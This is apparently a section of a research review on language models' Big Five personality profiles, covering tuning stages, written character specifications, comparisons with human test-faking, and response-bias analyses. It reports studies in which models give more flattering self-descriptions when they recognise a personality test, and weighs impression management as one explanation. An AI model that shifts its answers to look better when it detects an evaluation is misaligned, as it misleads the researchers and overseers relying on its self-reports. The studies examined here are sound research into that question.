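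### Does tuning narrow the spread?

Han and colleagues measured six traits and found that scores varied less in the tuned models than in the base models on all but agreeableness, where the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.54). The size of the reduction is uncertain because the paper's introduction gives 40 percent for the Big Five, while a figure caption gives 60 to 66 percent across traits. The tuned models' answers were also more coherent. Self-regulation scores were related to all the Big Five traits in the tuned models, but only to conscientiousness and agreeableness in the base models.

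The fall of 15 to 33 percent in *Evaluation Drift in LLM Personality Induction* came after researchers fine-tuned models to have particular personalities, using about 2,100 personal essays whose writers had Big Five labels. One of the models, GPT-3.5 Turbo, was already chat-tuned. The result is therefore weak evidence of what happens when a developer turns a base model into an assistant.

It is also unclear whether the 15 to 33 percent drop is in the standard deviation, as stated in the text, or in the variance, as the same figures are labeled in the table. If it is in the variance, the standard deviations fell by only about 8 to 18 percent.

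The figures measure spread across 32 personality types requested in the prompts, one for each combination of high and low on the five traits. A smaller spread might mean that the models answered more consistently or distinguished less between the types. Fine-tuned models showed no sign of better imitation. They matched the full requested profile in at most 2 of the 32 cases, while one model matched 3 before fine-tuning.

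Chat-tuned models can still describe other personalities. Serapio-García and colleagues used adjectives such as "extremely anxious" to request nine levels of each trait. Between the lowest and highest levels, GPT-4o's median score rose from 1.07 to 4.66 on agreeableness and from 1.27 to 4.60 on neuroticism. The small Llama 2-Chat 7B rose only from 2.97 to 3.50 on neuroticism.

Lee and colleagues also found high neuroticism hard to elicit. When they prompted four tuned models to be highly neurotic, the models chose "high" options about 72 percent of the time, compared with an average of about 86 percent across all traits when prompted for high levels. They suspected that safety training causes a similar resistance to psychopathy. The experiment had no base models for comparison, so it cannot show whether tuning causes the resistance to either trait.

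### Demonstrations and preference ratings

Developers usually tune a base model in stages, starting with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on example conversations. The assistant's replies in these conversations are usually patient, polite and well organised, and training raises the probability the model assigns to each word in them. Few of the replies mention the assistant's personality. But the model learns to continue a conversation as this kind of writer would, so its most probable answers to a personality questionnaire may be the ones such a writer would give.

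If demonstrations cause the profile, most of the change should appear when the model is trained on them, and the model should shift toward the traits they show.

The next stage usually uses preference ratings, in which people or other models compare two replies to the same message. Training then makes the preferred kind of reply more probable. One common method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), raises the probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one. If raters like warm replies and dislike irritable or anxious ones, the model should become warmer and calmer, even if nobody rates its answers to a personality questionnaire. This explanation predicts that the model's personality profile will shift further after this stage, toward whatever the raters reward.

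According to Neuroscience News' *AI Tweaks Personality Tests to Appear More Likable*, Salecha and colleagues think models' socially desirable answers probably come from the final training step, in which people choose the responses they prefer. They did not test this by comparing training stages.

Lee and colleagues' data allow such a comparison for two series of models, one running from Llama 2 7B to the assistant Tulu 2 and the other from Mistral 7B to the assistant Zephyr. The table shows the change in TRAIT scores at each stage, again averaged over three prompt wordings.

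| Stage | Agreeableness | Openness | Extraversion | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, after demonstrations | +22.8 | −6.0 | −19.8 | −13.7 |
| Tulu 2, after preference training | −0.6 | −1.3 | −0.3 | +1.8 |
| Mistral 7B, after demonstrations | −0.1 | −6.0 | −6.0 | +4.9 |
| Zephyr, after preference training | −6.5 | −8.4 | −0.1 | +16.9 |

In the Llama 2 series, nearly all the change came from training on demonstrations. Lee and colleagues report almost the same result with one of the three prompts. Agreeableness rose by 22.9 points after training on demonstrations and by 0.6 after preference training. They conclude that demonstrations mostly determine a model's personality.

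The Mistral series does not fit that conclusion. Training on demonstrations left agreeableness unchanged, and preference training had the larger effect on neuroticism, raising it. Both series used the same preference ratings, UltraFeedback, so the effect of ratings must also depend on the model or on other details of its training.

To find out why demonstrations matter, Lee and colleagues trained a classifier on TRAIT and used it to label the training data. On seven of the eight traits, Tulu 2 changed in the same direction as the imbalance in its demonstrations. UltraFeedback was almost perfectly balanced on every trait, which would explain why it had so little effect on Tulu 2.

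But the size of an imbalance did not predict the size of the change. Agreeable examples outnumbered disagreeable ones by only 0.8 percentage points, yet agreeableness rose by 22.9 points. For openness, "low" examples outnumbered "high" ones by 31 percentage points, and the score fell by 8.2 points. Across several models, the researchers found a correlation of 0.79 between imbalance and change, but only after excluding openness as an outlier, which left seven data points. The classifier is also imprecise. It nearly always identified whether an IPIP-NEO item was high or low, but it named the right trait only about 64 percent of the time.

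Two other findings suggest that demonstrations can be enough. Google built Flan-PaLM by training PaLM on example tasks and answers, without preference ratings. At 62 billion parameters, its scores on the two questionnaires in Serapio-García and colleagues' study correlated at 0.87, compared with 0.05 for the base model. Preference ratings are therefore not necessary for consistent answers, but this does not show why the answers are desirable. *Personality Vector* (2025) cites earlier work in which supervised fine-tuning was better than DPO at giving models chosen personality traits. That work set out to change personality, whereas ordinary assistant training may do so only as a side effect.

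None of these studies isolates the effect of preference ratings. To do that, researchers would need to start with one model already trained on demonstrations, train copies of it on sets of ratings that differ only in how much they reward warmth and calm, and give all the copies the same questions. UltraFeedback can't replace such a test because its ratings hardly favour either end of any trait.

### Written character specifications

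Some developers also write down the character they want. Anthropic publishes a constitution for Claude, and OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, and both describe the manner an assistant should have as well as what it may do. Developers can train a model to fit such a description in both of the stages already described, by using it to write or select demonstrations, to decide which of two replies is better, or to have a model produce training examples that match it.

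*Persona Cartography*, a LessWrong post, describes one such procedure for the Big Five. The researchers write a constitution for a trait and use it to generate pairs of better and worse replies for DPO. They then use supervised fine-tuning on text in which the model reflects on itself. The training changes only a small set of added parameters, called an adapter, so the researchers can combine traits or adjust their strength.

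If specifications determine the profile, a constitution that describes an anxious, quarrelsome assistant should produce one, provided the training works. Developers whose documents emphasise different traits should also get different profiles. If the profile instead came mainly from a general preference for pleasant replies, assistants would resemble one another whatever their developers had written. Many models do have similar profiles, which fits the second explanation, but they would also be similar if most developers specified much the same character.

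Training adapters on one model with different constitutions could separate these explanations, because the starting model and the method would stay the same. Comparing successive commercial releases cannot separate them, because a developer can change the base model, the demonstrations, the ratings and the specification all at once. For example, Claude's agreeableness fell over several releases in Personality Bench, but the fall could reflect any of these changes.

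## Do models answer like a person trying to make a good impression?

People who want to impress an employer also describe themselves as calm, organised and kind. Psychologists have measured how far people shift their answers to do this, which gives a standard for judging the models' profile.

### How people fake a personality test

In instructed faking experiments, participants answer a questionnaire once honestly and once to make the best possible impression. Viswesvaran and Ones combined such experiments in a 1999 meta-analysis, reported in Huber, Kuncel and colleagues' *Faking and the Validity of Personality Tests* (2021). People who answered both ways raised their scores by 0.93 SDs on emotional stability and 0.89 on conscientiousness, but only 0.47 on agreeableness. A later meta-analysis by Speer, Wegmeyer and colleagues (2023), *Comparing Forced-Choice and Single-Stimulus Personality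 Scores on a Level Playing Field*, found an average shift of 0.75 on ordinary rating scales, and 0.99 for traits that were especially desirable in the situation.

Real job applicants shift less. Birkeland, Manson and colleagues (2006) combined 33 studies comparing applicants with non-applicants in *A Meta-analytic Investigation of Applicant Faking on Personality Measures*. Applicants scored about 0.45 SDs higher on conscientiousness and emotional stability, but only 0.11 higher on extraversion and 0.13 higher on openness. For some jobs, such as sales, the order of the traits by size of difference changed substantially, so applicants seem to adjust their answers to the job. These are mostly comparisons between groups, so some of the difference may exist because people who apply for jobs differ from those who don't, rather than because applicants fake their answers.

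Huber and colleagues measured 15 work-related traits in an experiment with 652 people. When they asked people to answer as an ideal employee would, scores on rating scales rose by an average of 0.81 SDs. They offered other participants a chance at a $10 bonus for having traits employers would want, but warned them that false answers could disqualify them. These participants scored only 0.13 SDs higher than people who answered honestly. People can therefore distort their answers far more than a small incentive leads them to.

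Faking also makes traits correlate more strongly, because someone who exaggerates one virtue tends to exaggerate the others. In the same experiment, a single general factor explained 36 percent of the variance in honest answers and 61 percent in faked ones. A person's honest and faked scores on the same trait correlated at only 0.32, so the faked scores were a poor guide to the honest ones. Across language models, four of the Big Five traits correlate so strongly that they nearly merge, which resembles the effect of faking. But the same correlations would appear if developers had trained some models to be more pleasant than others in every respect.

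A narrow spread is a less reliable sign of faking. Wetzel, Frick and Brown (2020), in *Does multidimensional forced-choice prevent faking?*, had 1,867 people answer honestly and then as applicants to a master's programme in psychology. Among those who used a rating scale, faked answers varied less than honest ones on 54 of 67 statements, but trait scores calculated from the faked answers varied more than the honest scores on every trait except agreeableness.

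### Comparing the models with human fakers

The table compares these shifts with the average gaps between models and people in PsychoBench and the study by Bodroža and colleagues. All figures are in human SDs, and positive numbers are in the desirable direction.

| Group | Agreeableness | Emotional stability | Conscientiousness | Openness | Extraversion | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in instructed faking experiments | 0.47 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
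| Job applicants, as quoted by Huber and colleagues | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.30 |
| Five models in PsychoBench | 1.31 | 1.63 | 1.26 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 1.07 |
| Seven models on the BFI-2, pretending to be human | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.36 |

The PsychoBench models score further from the human average than the average person does when faking. The models asked to pretend to be human score about as far from it as job applicants do. This comparison assumes that people in the norm samples answered honestly, but people who take a personality test online may also flatter themselves a little.

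The models differ from human fakers mainly on agreeableness. When people fake, they raise agreeableness the least of the five traits, but the PsychoBench models exceed people on it more than on any trait except emotional stability. Many human experiments involve an imaginary job, and compassion may not seem useful for getting one. When Huber and colleagues made people choose between statements, those posing as ideal employees raised their cooperativeness but lowered their compassion. The models' profile is closer to the impression a good nurse or teacher might want to make than to the one a typical job applicant would.

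Some questionnaires include a lie scale, which asks about small faults that nearly everyone has and counts how many the respondent denies. When GPT-4o simulated a sample of Spanish people in *How Well Do Simulated Population Samples with GPT-4 Align with Real Ones?*, it had high lie scores on the Eysenck questionnaire. But the real people in an earlier study scored even higher, so this is poor evidence that the model's answers were more flattering than people's.

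### GPT-4 with one question and with twenty

*Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (Salecha, Ireland and colleagues, 2024) provides the best-known evidence that models shift their answers during a test. The researchers gave eight models a 100-item Big Five questionnaire in batches of different sizes and started a new conversation for each batch. If a model's score reflected only a fixed trait, batch size should not affect it.

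It made a large difference for GPT-4. The table shows the model's average scores over 30 trials, and the last column uses the human SDs from Hughes, Costello and colleagues' norms.

| Trait | One question per prompt | Twenty questions per prompt | Change in human SDs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 3.64 | 4.41 | +1.20 |
| Neuroticism | 2.87 | 2.02 | −1.11 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 4.20 | +1.42 |
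| Openness | 3.31 | 4.09 | +1.40 |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | 3.74 | +0.89 |

The average shift was 1.20 SDs. On the Open Psychometrics norm, GPT-4's agreeableness rose from slightly below average to about the 81st percentile. So the familiar agreeable and calm profile appeared only when the model saw many questions together.

The other models' scores shifted in the same direction. When the number of questions per prompt increased from one to ten, the average shift was 1.06 human SDs for GPT-4, 0.98 for Llama 3, 0.62 for Claude 3 Opus, 0.48 for GPT-3.5 and 0.18 for Llama 2. Salecha and colleagues conclude that larger and more recent models have a stronger bias. That holds within each developer's models, but Claude 3 Opus shifted less than the older GPT-4. All eight models date from 2024 or earlier, so the trend may not have continued.

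GPT-4's average shift is within the range that people can produce when told to fake. It is larger than the human averages of 0.7 to 0.8 SDs in instructed faking, but people using a rating scale in Wetzel and colleagues' experiment lowered their neuroticism scores by 1.38 SDs. In Stanford HAI's *Large Language Models Just Want To Be Liked* (2025), Johannes Eichstaedt, one of the researchers, called the effect size "insane" and said that it never occurs in humans, which is true only of people who have not been told to fake. But GPT-4 was not told to impress anyone, and people who merely have a reason to do so shift much less.

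### Is it recognition of the test?

Salecha and colleagues attribute the shift to the models recognising that they are being evaluated. They showed each model five randomly chosen items and asked where the items came from. GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified the source as a personality survey more than 90 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent for PaLM 2 and 45 percent for GPT-3.5.

Recognition alone doesn't determine the size of the shift. Claude 3 recognised the survey about twice as often as GPT-3.5, yet Claude 3 Opus shifted only slightly more (0.62 versus 0.48 standard deviations).

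The researchers also told GPT-4 that it was completing a Big Five survey. This made its answers more desirable even with a single question in the prompt, by about as much as showing it five questions without the label. This is the most informative part of the study because the label identifies the test without adding questions.

The evidence did not support several simpler explanations. Paraphrased items produced a similar shift, so the models were probably not just repeating memorised answers. The order of the items made little difference, and the shift appeared at temperatures from 0 to 1.2.

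Acquiescence explains part of the shift but not all of it. When the researchers rewrote every item so that agreement lowered the trait score, GPT-4's average shift fell from 1.22 to 0.54 SDs. When agreement raised the score on every item, it was 1.15. If acquiescence were the only cause, reversing the items would have reversed the shift. A rough calculation can separate the two effects by assuming that they simply add up:

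desirability + agreement = 1.15

desirability − agreement = 0.54

This gives about 0.85 SDs for desirability and 0.30 for the net effect of agreeing more readily. The split is uncertain because the reversed items contained negations. If GPT-4 misread some of them, the shift would have shrunk for a reason unrelated to agreement.

### Staying consistent with earlier answers

When a model answers twenty questions at once, its earlier answers can influence its later ones, because language models tend to continue a pattern. If the first few answers described a kind, calm person, the rest might too. A longer batch would then produce a more extreme profile even if the model did not treat the questions as a test.

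Consistency can't be the whole explanation, because the label changed GPT-4's answers when there was only one question and no earlier answer to match. It also doesn't explain the direction of the shift, since a model that started with neutral answers and stayed consistent would remain neutral. It could still account for some of the additional shift between five and twenty questions.

The researchers have published the models' conversations, so it should be possible to check this directly. In a batch of twenty questions, the model gives its first answer after reading all of them. If recognition causes the shift, that answer should already be as desirable as the last, whereas if consistency causes it, the answers should become more desirable through the batch. The researchers randomised the question order in some trials, so differences between the items would largely average out.

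The single-question answers may instead be the unusual ones. GPT-4's five scores were all fairly close to the midpoint of 3, and extraversion was exactly 3.00. A model that answers "neutral" when it sees a statement without context would score like this. If so, seeing more questions would bring out its usual self-description rather than distort it. The individual answers could show whether GPT-4 did this, which the averages can't because equal numbers of high and low answers also average 3.00.

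### A later test with health questionnaires

O'Malley (2026), in *Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models*, used a similar design outside personality testing. In April 2025, he gave GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, o1 and o1-mini four questionnaires, on anxiety, depression, alcohol use and lifestyle. He told each model to imagine it was a random member of the public and presented the questions either separately or all together, with 100 trials of each.

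Answers became significantly more desirable in 14 of the 16 combinations of model and questionnaire. On the anxiety questionnaire, which is scored from 0 to 21, GPT-4o's score fell from 13.0 to 7.6. In one of the two exceptions, GPT-4o mini gave less desirable answers, reporting more alcohol use when it saw all the questions together.

The full questionnaire may simply have helped the models recognise what they were answering and give a more realistic answer for a random member of the public, although the result looks like support for Salecha and colleagues. The human averages in the paper suggest this explanation, because seeing the whole questionnaire moved the model's score closer to the human average in 15 of the 16 combinations. These include GPT-4o mini's increase in alcohol use, though that score moved only very slightly closer. The average person scores about 3 on the anxiety questionnaire,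 so GPT-4o still described someone unusually anxious after the shift, whereas a person trying to look healthy would have reported almost no symptoms.

O'Malley lists other explanations that the design can't exclude, such as the longer prompt leading the model to write more clinically. His results therefore add little to the case for impression management. GPT-4's Big Five scores are harder to explain by realism, because they moved from near the human average to well above it on most traits.

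### Honest and flattering answers in newer models

In December 2025, Okada and colleagues ran an instructed faking experiment on nine models released that year, three versions each of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5. Each model answered as 50 personas whose Big Five scores the researchers had chosen in advance. In the prompt, the researchers described the persona using adjectives for each trait, qualified by phrases such as "very" or "a bit". They then asked the model either to be as honest as possible or to give a really good impression.

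The nine models rated 60 statements on a seven-point scale. Instructing them to make a good impression shifted their scores in the desirable direction for every model on all five traits, and all 45 shifts were statistically significant.

Each request contained only one statement, so the models had no access to their earlier answers. Consistency with those answers therefore can't explain these shifts, and current models don't need a long questionnaire to produce a flattering profile when prompted to.

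### Pairs of equally desirable statements

The models also answered the same 60 statements in a forced-choice format. The researchers arranged the statements in 30 pairs, and the model indicated which statement in each pair described it better and by how much, again on a seven-point scale. A respondent who wants to look good can agree with every flattering statement when rating statements separately, but if two paired statements are equally flattering, choosing between them offers no obvious advantage.

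Okada and colleagues built the pairs using desirability ratings by GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the same ratings that gave a picture of the ideal personality. A program searched for pairs of statements that measured different traits but had nearly the same rating. It had to use 12 statements for each trait and include every combination of two traits three times. The largest difference within a pair was 0.18 on the nine-point scale, and the average was 0.03. For example, "Am concerned about others" is paired with "Carry out my plans" (both 8.87), and "Avoid contacts with others" with "Fear for the worst" (both 2.17).

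With these pairs, only 4 of the 45 shifts were statistically significant. Moderate shifts could have gone undetected, because with 50 personas and a strict correction for the number of tests, a shift needed a paired effect size of roughly 0.5 to be significant. The researchers note that some models still had non-negligible shifts.

Forced choice also reduces faking in people, though by less. Speer and colleagues found an average shift of 0.41 SDs with forced choice, compared with 0.75 with ratings. *Does Forcing Reduce Faking?* (Cao and Drasgow, 2019) found a shift of only 0.06 SDs between low-stakes and high-stakes situations. In Wetzel and colleagues' experiment, which also matched statements by desirability, the shift was 0.49 to 0.93 SDs smaller with forced choice than with ratings, depending on the trait.

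### What the matched pairs can't measure

Part of this reduction follows from how the test works. Simply counting choices would give every respondent the same total, because a point for one trait is a point lost for another. Okada and colleagues instead used a statistical model in which each statement has a certain appeal to the respondent:

appeal = weight of the statement × respondent's score on the trait

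The answer depends on the difference between the two appeals, divided by √2. The weight is positive for a forward-keyed statement and negative for a reverse-keyed one.

In the published list, both statements in every pair describe the desirable end of a trait, or both describe the undesirable end. If a respondent becomes equally more agreeable, organised, calm, open and outgoing, both statements in a desirable pair become more appealing, and both in an undesirable pair become less appealing. When the two weights are equal in size, both appeals change by the same amount, so the answer stays the same. The test can therefore detect such a rise only to the extent that the weights differ.

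The models' profile is unusual because of its average level across the five traits. Matched pairs are poor at detecting a high average, whether it is faked or genuine. They are better at measuring differences between traits, such as whether a respondent is more agreeable than organised.

Wetzel and colleagues found evidence of this limit in people when they asked experts to fill in the questionnaire exactly as an ideal applicant would. On the rating scale, the experts' conscientiousness score was 3.06 SDs above the participants' honest average, but with matched forced choice it was only 0.74 SDs above.

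The same limit helps explain why forced choice was worse than ratings at recovering the personas' intended scores. Okada and colleagues correlated the scores they had assigned to the personas with the scores each model produced under honest instructions. The correlations were often higher with ratings, but most models still reached at least 0.50 with forced choice.

The expected loss can be estimated from the correlations between traits that the researchers used to create the personas, which average 0.31 when neuroticism is reversed. The average of a persona's five scores then has a variance of (1 + 4 × 0.31) / 5 = 0.45. A test that perfectly measured the differences between a persona's traits, but did not measure their average level at all, would correlate at about √(1 − 0.45) = 0.74 with the intended scores. Real tests also contain random error, and the forced-choice version used only 30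 answers instead of 60.

Forced choice doesn't necessarily recover honest answers from people who fake. In Wetzel and colleagues' experiment, honest and faked scores correlated at 0.13 to 0.36 on the matched forced-choice questionnaire and 0.19 to 0.31 on the rating version. Forced choice made the average faked scores less flattering, but it didn't make an individual's faked scores much more informative about their honest ones.

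### Comparing these shifts with people and with default answers

Okada and colleagues describe the shifts on the rating scale as comparable in size to human faking. But they use a paired effect size, which is not the number of human SDs by which a score moves:

paired effect size = average shift / SD of the shifts across personas

If every persona shifts by nearly the same amount, the SD in the denominator is small and the effect size is large, even when the shift itself is modest. Where honest and faked scores have the same spread and correlate at r, the relationship is

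paired effect size = shift in SDs between personas / √(2(1 − r))

A shift of half an SD gives a paired effect size of 0.43 if the correlation between the paired scores is 0.32, the average that Huber and colleagues found in people. If the correlation is 0.9, the same shift gives 1.12. A model that keeps the personas in almost the same order will therefore seem to fake much more than people do, even when the average change is identical. A fair comparison would require the same questionnaire, scoring and effect size measure for models and people.

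The personas also limit what the experiment reveals about a model's default answers. "Honest" here means faithful to the persona, so a model that plays an anxious person honestly should report high neuroticism. The experiment shows that models can identify flattering answers and give them on request, but not that they do so without being asked.

Okada and colleagues needed personas with known target scores to distinguish a format that resists faking from one that pushes every score towards the middle. To study default answers, researchers could drop the personas and compare a prompt with no special instruction, one that asks for honesty and one that asks for a good impression. If asking for honesty made a model's answers less flattering, that would be some evidence that its default answers are exaggerated.

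### Impression management, imitation or an accurate report

Flattering answers may be accurate, so they don't by themselves prove socially desirable responding. A kind, calm person and someone pretending to be one may fill in a questionnaire identically. At least three explanations fit a model that describes itself as kind and calm.

Deliberate impression management requires the most of a model. It would need some information about how it usually behaves, a judgement about which answer looks better, and a tendency to choose that answer for that reason. Okada and colleagues' results show that models can make the judgement. The effect of the survey label on GPT-4 shows that the apparent purpose of a question affects the answer. Neither study shows that a model had a more accurate answer available and chose not to give it.

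Imitation could explain the flattering answers without assuming that models aim to impress the reader. Flattering self-descriptions are common in the text that models learn from, so a prompt that looks like a personality test could make them more probable. Eichstaedt gives roughly this account in the Stanford HAI interview and points out that nobody trained the models to answer personality surveys this way.

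A study of social bias offers some indirect support for imitation. In *Social Bias or Social Desirability?*, Weeber, Hinz and colleagues (2026) had people and eleven models judge short descriptions of imaginary people, for instance as job applicants. Each description combined several details, such as nationality, gender and education, which makes the study's purpose less obvious. Earlier research found that this design reduces socially desirable answering in people, but it did not do so in chat-tuned models. On one task, people were most biased against the unemployed, whom a tuned version of Llama 70B rated most favourably.

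Disguising the evaluation did not reduce desirable answers, which suggests that models give such answers generally, not only when they notice an evaluation. But the descriptions still named the groups explicitly, so the purpose may have been obvious to a model. The study also concerned judgements of other people, and models may not show the same habit when they describe themselves.

The third possibility is that the answers are accurate. If developers succeeded in training a model to be patient and even-tempered, it would be right to describe itself that way. GPT-4's results count against this explanation, because 3.64 and 4.41 can't both be accurate measures of one fixed level of agreeableness. The explanation could still hold if the single-question answers were only neutral replies to statements without context. A model may also be more agreeable than most people but exaggerate the difference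 in its answers.

The table lists experiments that could help separate the explanations.

| Experiment | Impression management | Imitation | Accurate report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convince the model that nobody will read or score its answers | Less flattering answers | Little change if the questions look the same | No change |
| Describe an assessor who values bluntness, without asking the model to please anyone | Blunter self-description | Depends on similar examples in the training text | No change |
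| Train the model to behave in a quarrelsome way, without training on self-descriptions | Still flattering when there is something to gain | Probably still flattering | Quarrelsome self-description |

The third experiment is the best test of whether self-reports are accurate, because it changes the models' behaviour, and accurate reports should change with it. Comparing existing models' answers with their behaviour is a weaker version of the same test.

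Separating impression management from imitation is harder. Human writing includes many examples of people adjusting their answers to suit an employer, so a model could reproduce that pattern without any goal of its own. It might help if a model wrote in its reasoning that it was choosing the answer that looked best, but that statement could also be imitation. Researchers could get stronger evidence by looking inside the model for a signal that predicts how it behaves, then checking whether that signal stays the same when the model describes itself more favorably. They could then alter the part of the model that represents being evaluated and see whether the answer changes while the signal does not.

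## How much of the profile does the questionnaire produce?

If a model's profile comes from impression management, imitation or accurate reporting, its answers depend on the content of the items. In June 2026, Meyer and colleagues measured how much of the difference between models comes from response bias rather than item content. They gave the IPIP-NEO-300 to 56 chat-tuned models and compared the answers with those of the 20,993 people in Johnson's archive.

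### Separating trait from bias

Their method starts from a simple model of how an answer arises:

answer to a forward-keyed item = trait + bias + noise

answer to a reverse-keyed item = (2 × midpoint − trait) + bias + noise

The midpoint of a 1-to-5 scale is 3. The trait is the respondent's level of, for example, agreeableness, and the bias is the size and direction of the response bias in scale points. The trait moves answers to the two kinds of item in opposite directions, while the bias moves both in the same direction. Noise largely averages out over many items.

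Let F be the mean answer to the forward-keyed items and R the mean raw answer to the reverse-keyed items, before the scoring is turned round. Then

trait = midpoint + (F − R) / 2

bias = (F + R) / 2 − midpoint

Suppose one model averages 4.2 on the forward-keyed agreeableness items and 2.2 on the reverse-keyed ones. Its trait estimate is 3 + (4.2 − 2.2)/2 = 4.0, and its bias is (4.2 + 2.2)/2 − 3 = 0.2. A second model also averages 4.2 on the forward-keyed items but 3.8 on the reverse-keyed ones, so it marks agreement with both kind and unkind descriptions of itself. Its trait estimate is 3.2, and its bias is 1.0.

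A researcher who used only the forward-keyed items would score both models 4.2 and call them equally agreeable. With only the reverse-keyed items, the first model would score 6 − 2.2 = 3.8 and the second 6 − 3.8 = 2.2, which would make the second look disagreeable. For any model, the gap between its forward-keyed and reverse-keyed scores is twice the bias.

### Results for models and people

To find out which component dominates, Meyer and colleagues correlated F with R across respondents. If respondents differ mainly in the trait, those with a high F have a low R and the correlation is negative. If they differ mainly in bias, it is positive. Under the model's assumptions,

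share of variance due to bias = (1 + correlation) / 2

Bias accounted for 81 to 90 percent of the variation between models, depending on the trait, and for 9 to 16 percent of the variation between people. These shares imply that the correlation between agreeing with statements that describe a trait and agreeing with statements that describe its opposite was about 0.62 to 0.80 for models and −0.82 to −0.68 for people. Models that agreed more with statements describing a kind person also tended to agree more with statements describing an unkind one.

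With 56 respondents, the 95 percent interval around the 81 percent figure is roughly 71 to 88 percent from sampling error alone. The true uncertainty is larger because many of the models belong to the same families, but it seems unlikely to explain a gap this wide.

Models can differ meaningfully in a trait even when the trait accounts for a small share of the variance. If biases in how the models use the scale had an SD of 0.8 points and made up 85 percent of the variance, the traits would have an SD of 0.8 × √(0.15 / 0.85) = 0.34 points. That is about half the human SD for agreeableness in several of the norm samples.

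More capable models were less biased. Across the personality scales and several measures of willingness to take risks, the average size of the bias was 0.48 for the 46 open models and 0.23 for the ten proprietary ones, which included versions of Claude, GPT-5.4 and Gemini. Individual models ranged from 0.15 to 0.99, while the average human respondent had a bias of 0.09. These averages overstate the models' bias on the personality scales, where the mean was 0.30, compared with 0.51 on the risk measures. If 1 is the largest possible value on this index, as the range suggests, 0.30 equals 0.6 points on a scale from 1 to 5.

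### Is it a habit of agreeing?

An earlier comparison seemed to show that models agree too much. In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, researchers gave three models the IPIP-50 and subtracted each model's average score on the reverse-keyed items from its average score on the forward-keyed ones, after putting both on the same scale. The difference was 0.6 for GPT-4 and about 1.5 for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, compared with an average close to zero in a sample of just over a million people. GPT-4's difference was higher than that of 89 percent of people, so a person could easily have it, but differences as large as the other two models' would be very rare in a person (p < 0.005).

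For a single trait, this difference equals twice the bias in Meyer and colleagues' formula, so the three models had biases of about 0.3 to 0.75 points. The conversion is approximate because Sühr and colleagues pooled all fifty items. The IPIP-50 spreads its reverse-keyed items unevenly across the traits, so someone who scores much higher on one trait than another can get a nonzero difference without any bias.

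All three models leaned towards agreement, but in the larger set of 56 models, some were above the unbiased baseline and some below it. Acquiescence does not explain this, because it would have pushed them all upwards. Each model's bias was stable in size and direction within a questionnaire, so random error does not explain it either. Meyer and colleagues leave the cause open.

Models' answering habits also change with the form of the question. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, asked five chat-tuned models to classify legal texts, first with two neutral options ("Valid" or "Void") and then as yes-or-no questions. In English, the yes-or-no wording raised the number of answers rejecting the first option by 31 to 203 percent. Four of the five models also said "no" more often when asked whether they *disagreed* with the first option, where "no" means agreement, so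 they favoured the word itself rather than disagreement. The German and Polish results showed no clear pattern. Unlike personality items, legal classifications have right and wrong answers, so the direction of this bias may not carry over to personality tests.

In PsychoBench, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored low on neuroticism on the BFI-44 but 21.8 out of 24 on the Eysenck questionnaire, where "yes" always counts towards neuroticism. If the model had the bias towards agreeing that Sühr and colleagues found in GPT-3.5, its BFI-44 answers would predict an Eysenck score of about 11, close to the human average. A bias of that size would explain only part of the difference between the two results, so some other feature of the yes-or-no format must explain the rest.

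### Why biased answers can look reliable

Psychologists judge a questionnaire partly by whether answers to items about the same trait are consistent. Bias can produce this consistency without any underlying trait. If every item is forward-keyed, meaning a higher rating indicates more of the trait, the items will correlate strongly when some respondents favor high ratings and others favor low ones regardless of content.

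Reverse keying exposes the problem. Once the reverse-keyed answers have been turned round, two items keyed in the same direction share the trait variance *plus* the bias variance, while two items keyed in opposite directions share the trait variance *minus* the bias variance. In a questionnaire with equal numbers of both, averaging over all pairs gives

average shared variance = trait variance − bias variance / (number of items − 1)

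The bias nearly cancels, and what remains is mostly trait. If there is very little trait variance, the result is negative.

Meyer and colleagues found this pattern across 29 scales, five from the IPIP-NEO-300 and 24 from the risk battery. On scales with few or no reverse-keyed items, the average correlation between items in the models' answers was 0.61. For a ten-item scale, that gives a Cronbach's alpha of 0.94, which most psychologists would call excellent. On balanced scales, the average correlation fell to around zero, and alpha was sometimes negative. The share of reverse-keyed items, which the researchers call response orthogonality, correlated at −0.95 with the models' apparent consistency and at −0.41 with people's.

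The pattern held under ten combinations of settings, including tests where models could see their earlier answers and tests with the answer options in reverse order. It was also nearly the same in models above and below 7.5 billion parameters. Leaving out the reverse-keyed items that contained a negation hardly changed the correlations between forward-keyed and reverse-keyed answers on the IPIP-NEO-300, so misread negations are not the cause.

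These results concern differences between models that answer without an assigned character. They are compatible with the high alphas that Serapio-García and colleagues found for Flan-PaLM 62B on the nearly balanced IPIP-NEO-300, because the biographies in that study's prompts created plenty of trait variance by giving the model different characters to describe. A chat-tuned model can therefore answer opposite items consistently when the prompt supplies a character.

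### Can bias make a model look agreeable and calm?

The response model also shows how much bias affects an ordinary questionnaire score. A forward-keyed item contributes trait + bias, and a reverse-keyed item contributes trait − bias once it has been turned round. If p is the share of reverse-keyed items,

score = trait + (1 − 2p) × bias

The table shows this formula's results for a respondent with a bias of +1, a strong tendency to agree. The signs reverse for a bias of −1.

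| Questionnaire | Change in agreeableness | Change in neuroticism |
|---|---|---|
| IPIP-50 | +0.20 | +0.60 |
| BFI-44 | +0.11 | +0.25 |
| BFI-2 | 0 | 0 |
| IPIP-NEO-300 | −0.20 | +0.10 |
| IPIP-NEO-120 | −0.42 | +0.42 |

On the IPIP-50 and the BFI-44, neither a habit of agreeing nor a habit of disagreeing can produce the usual profile. A habit of agreeing raises a model's agreeableness score slightly but also raises its neuroticism score, and a habit of disagreeing has the opposite effects. On the IPIP-50, GPT-3.5's bias of about 0.75 toward agreeing would add 0.45 points to its neuroticism score, so correcting for the bias would lower that score further.

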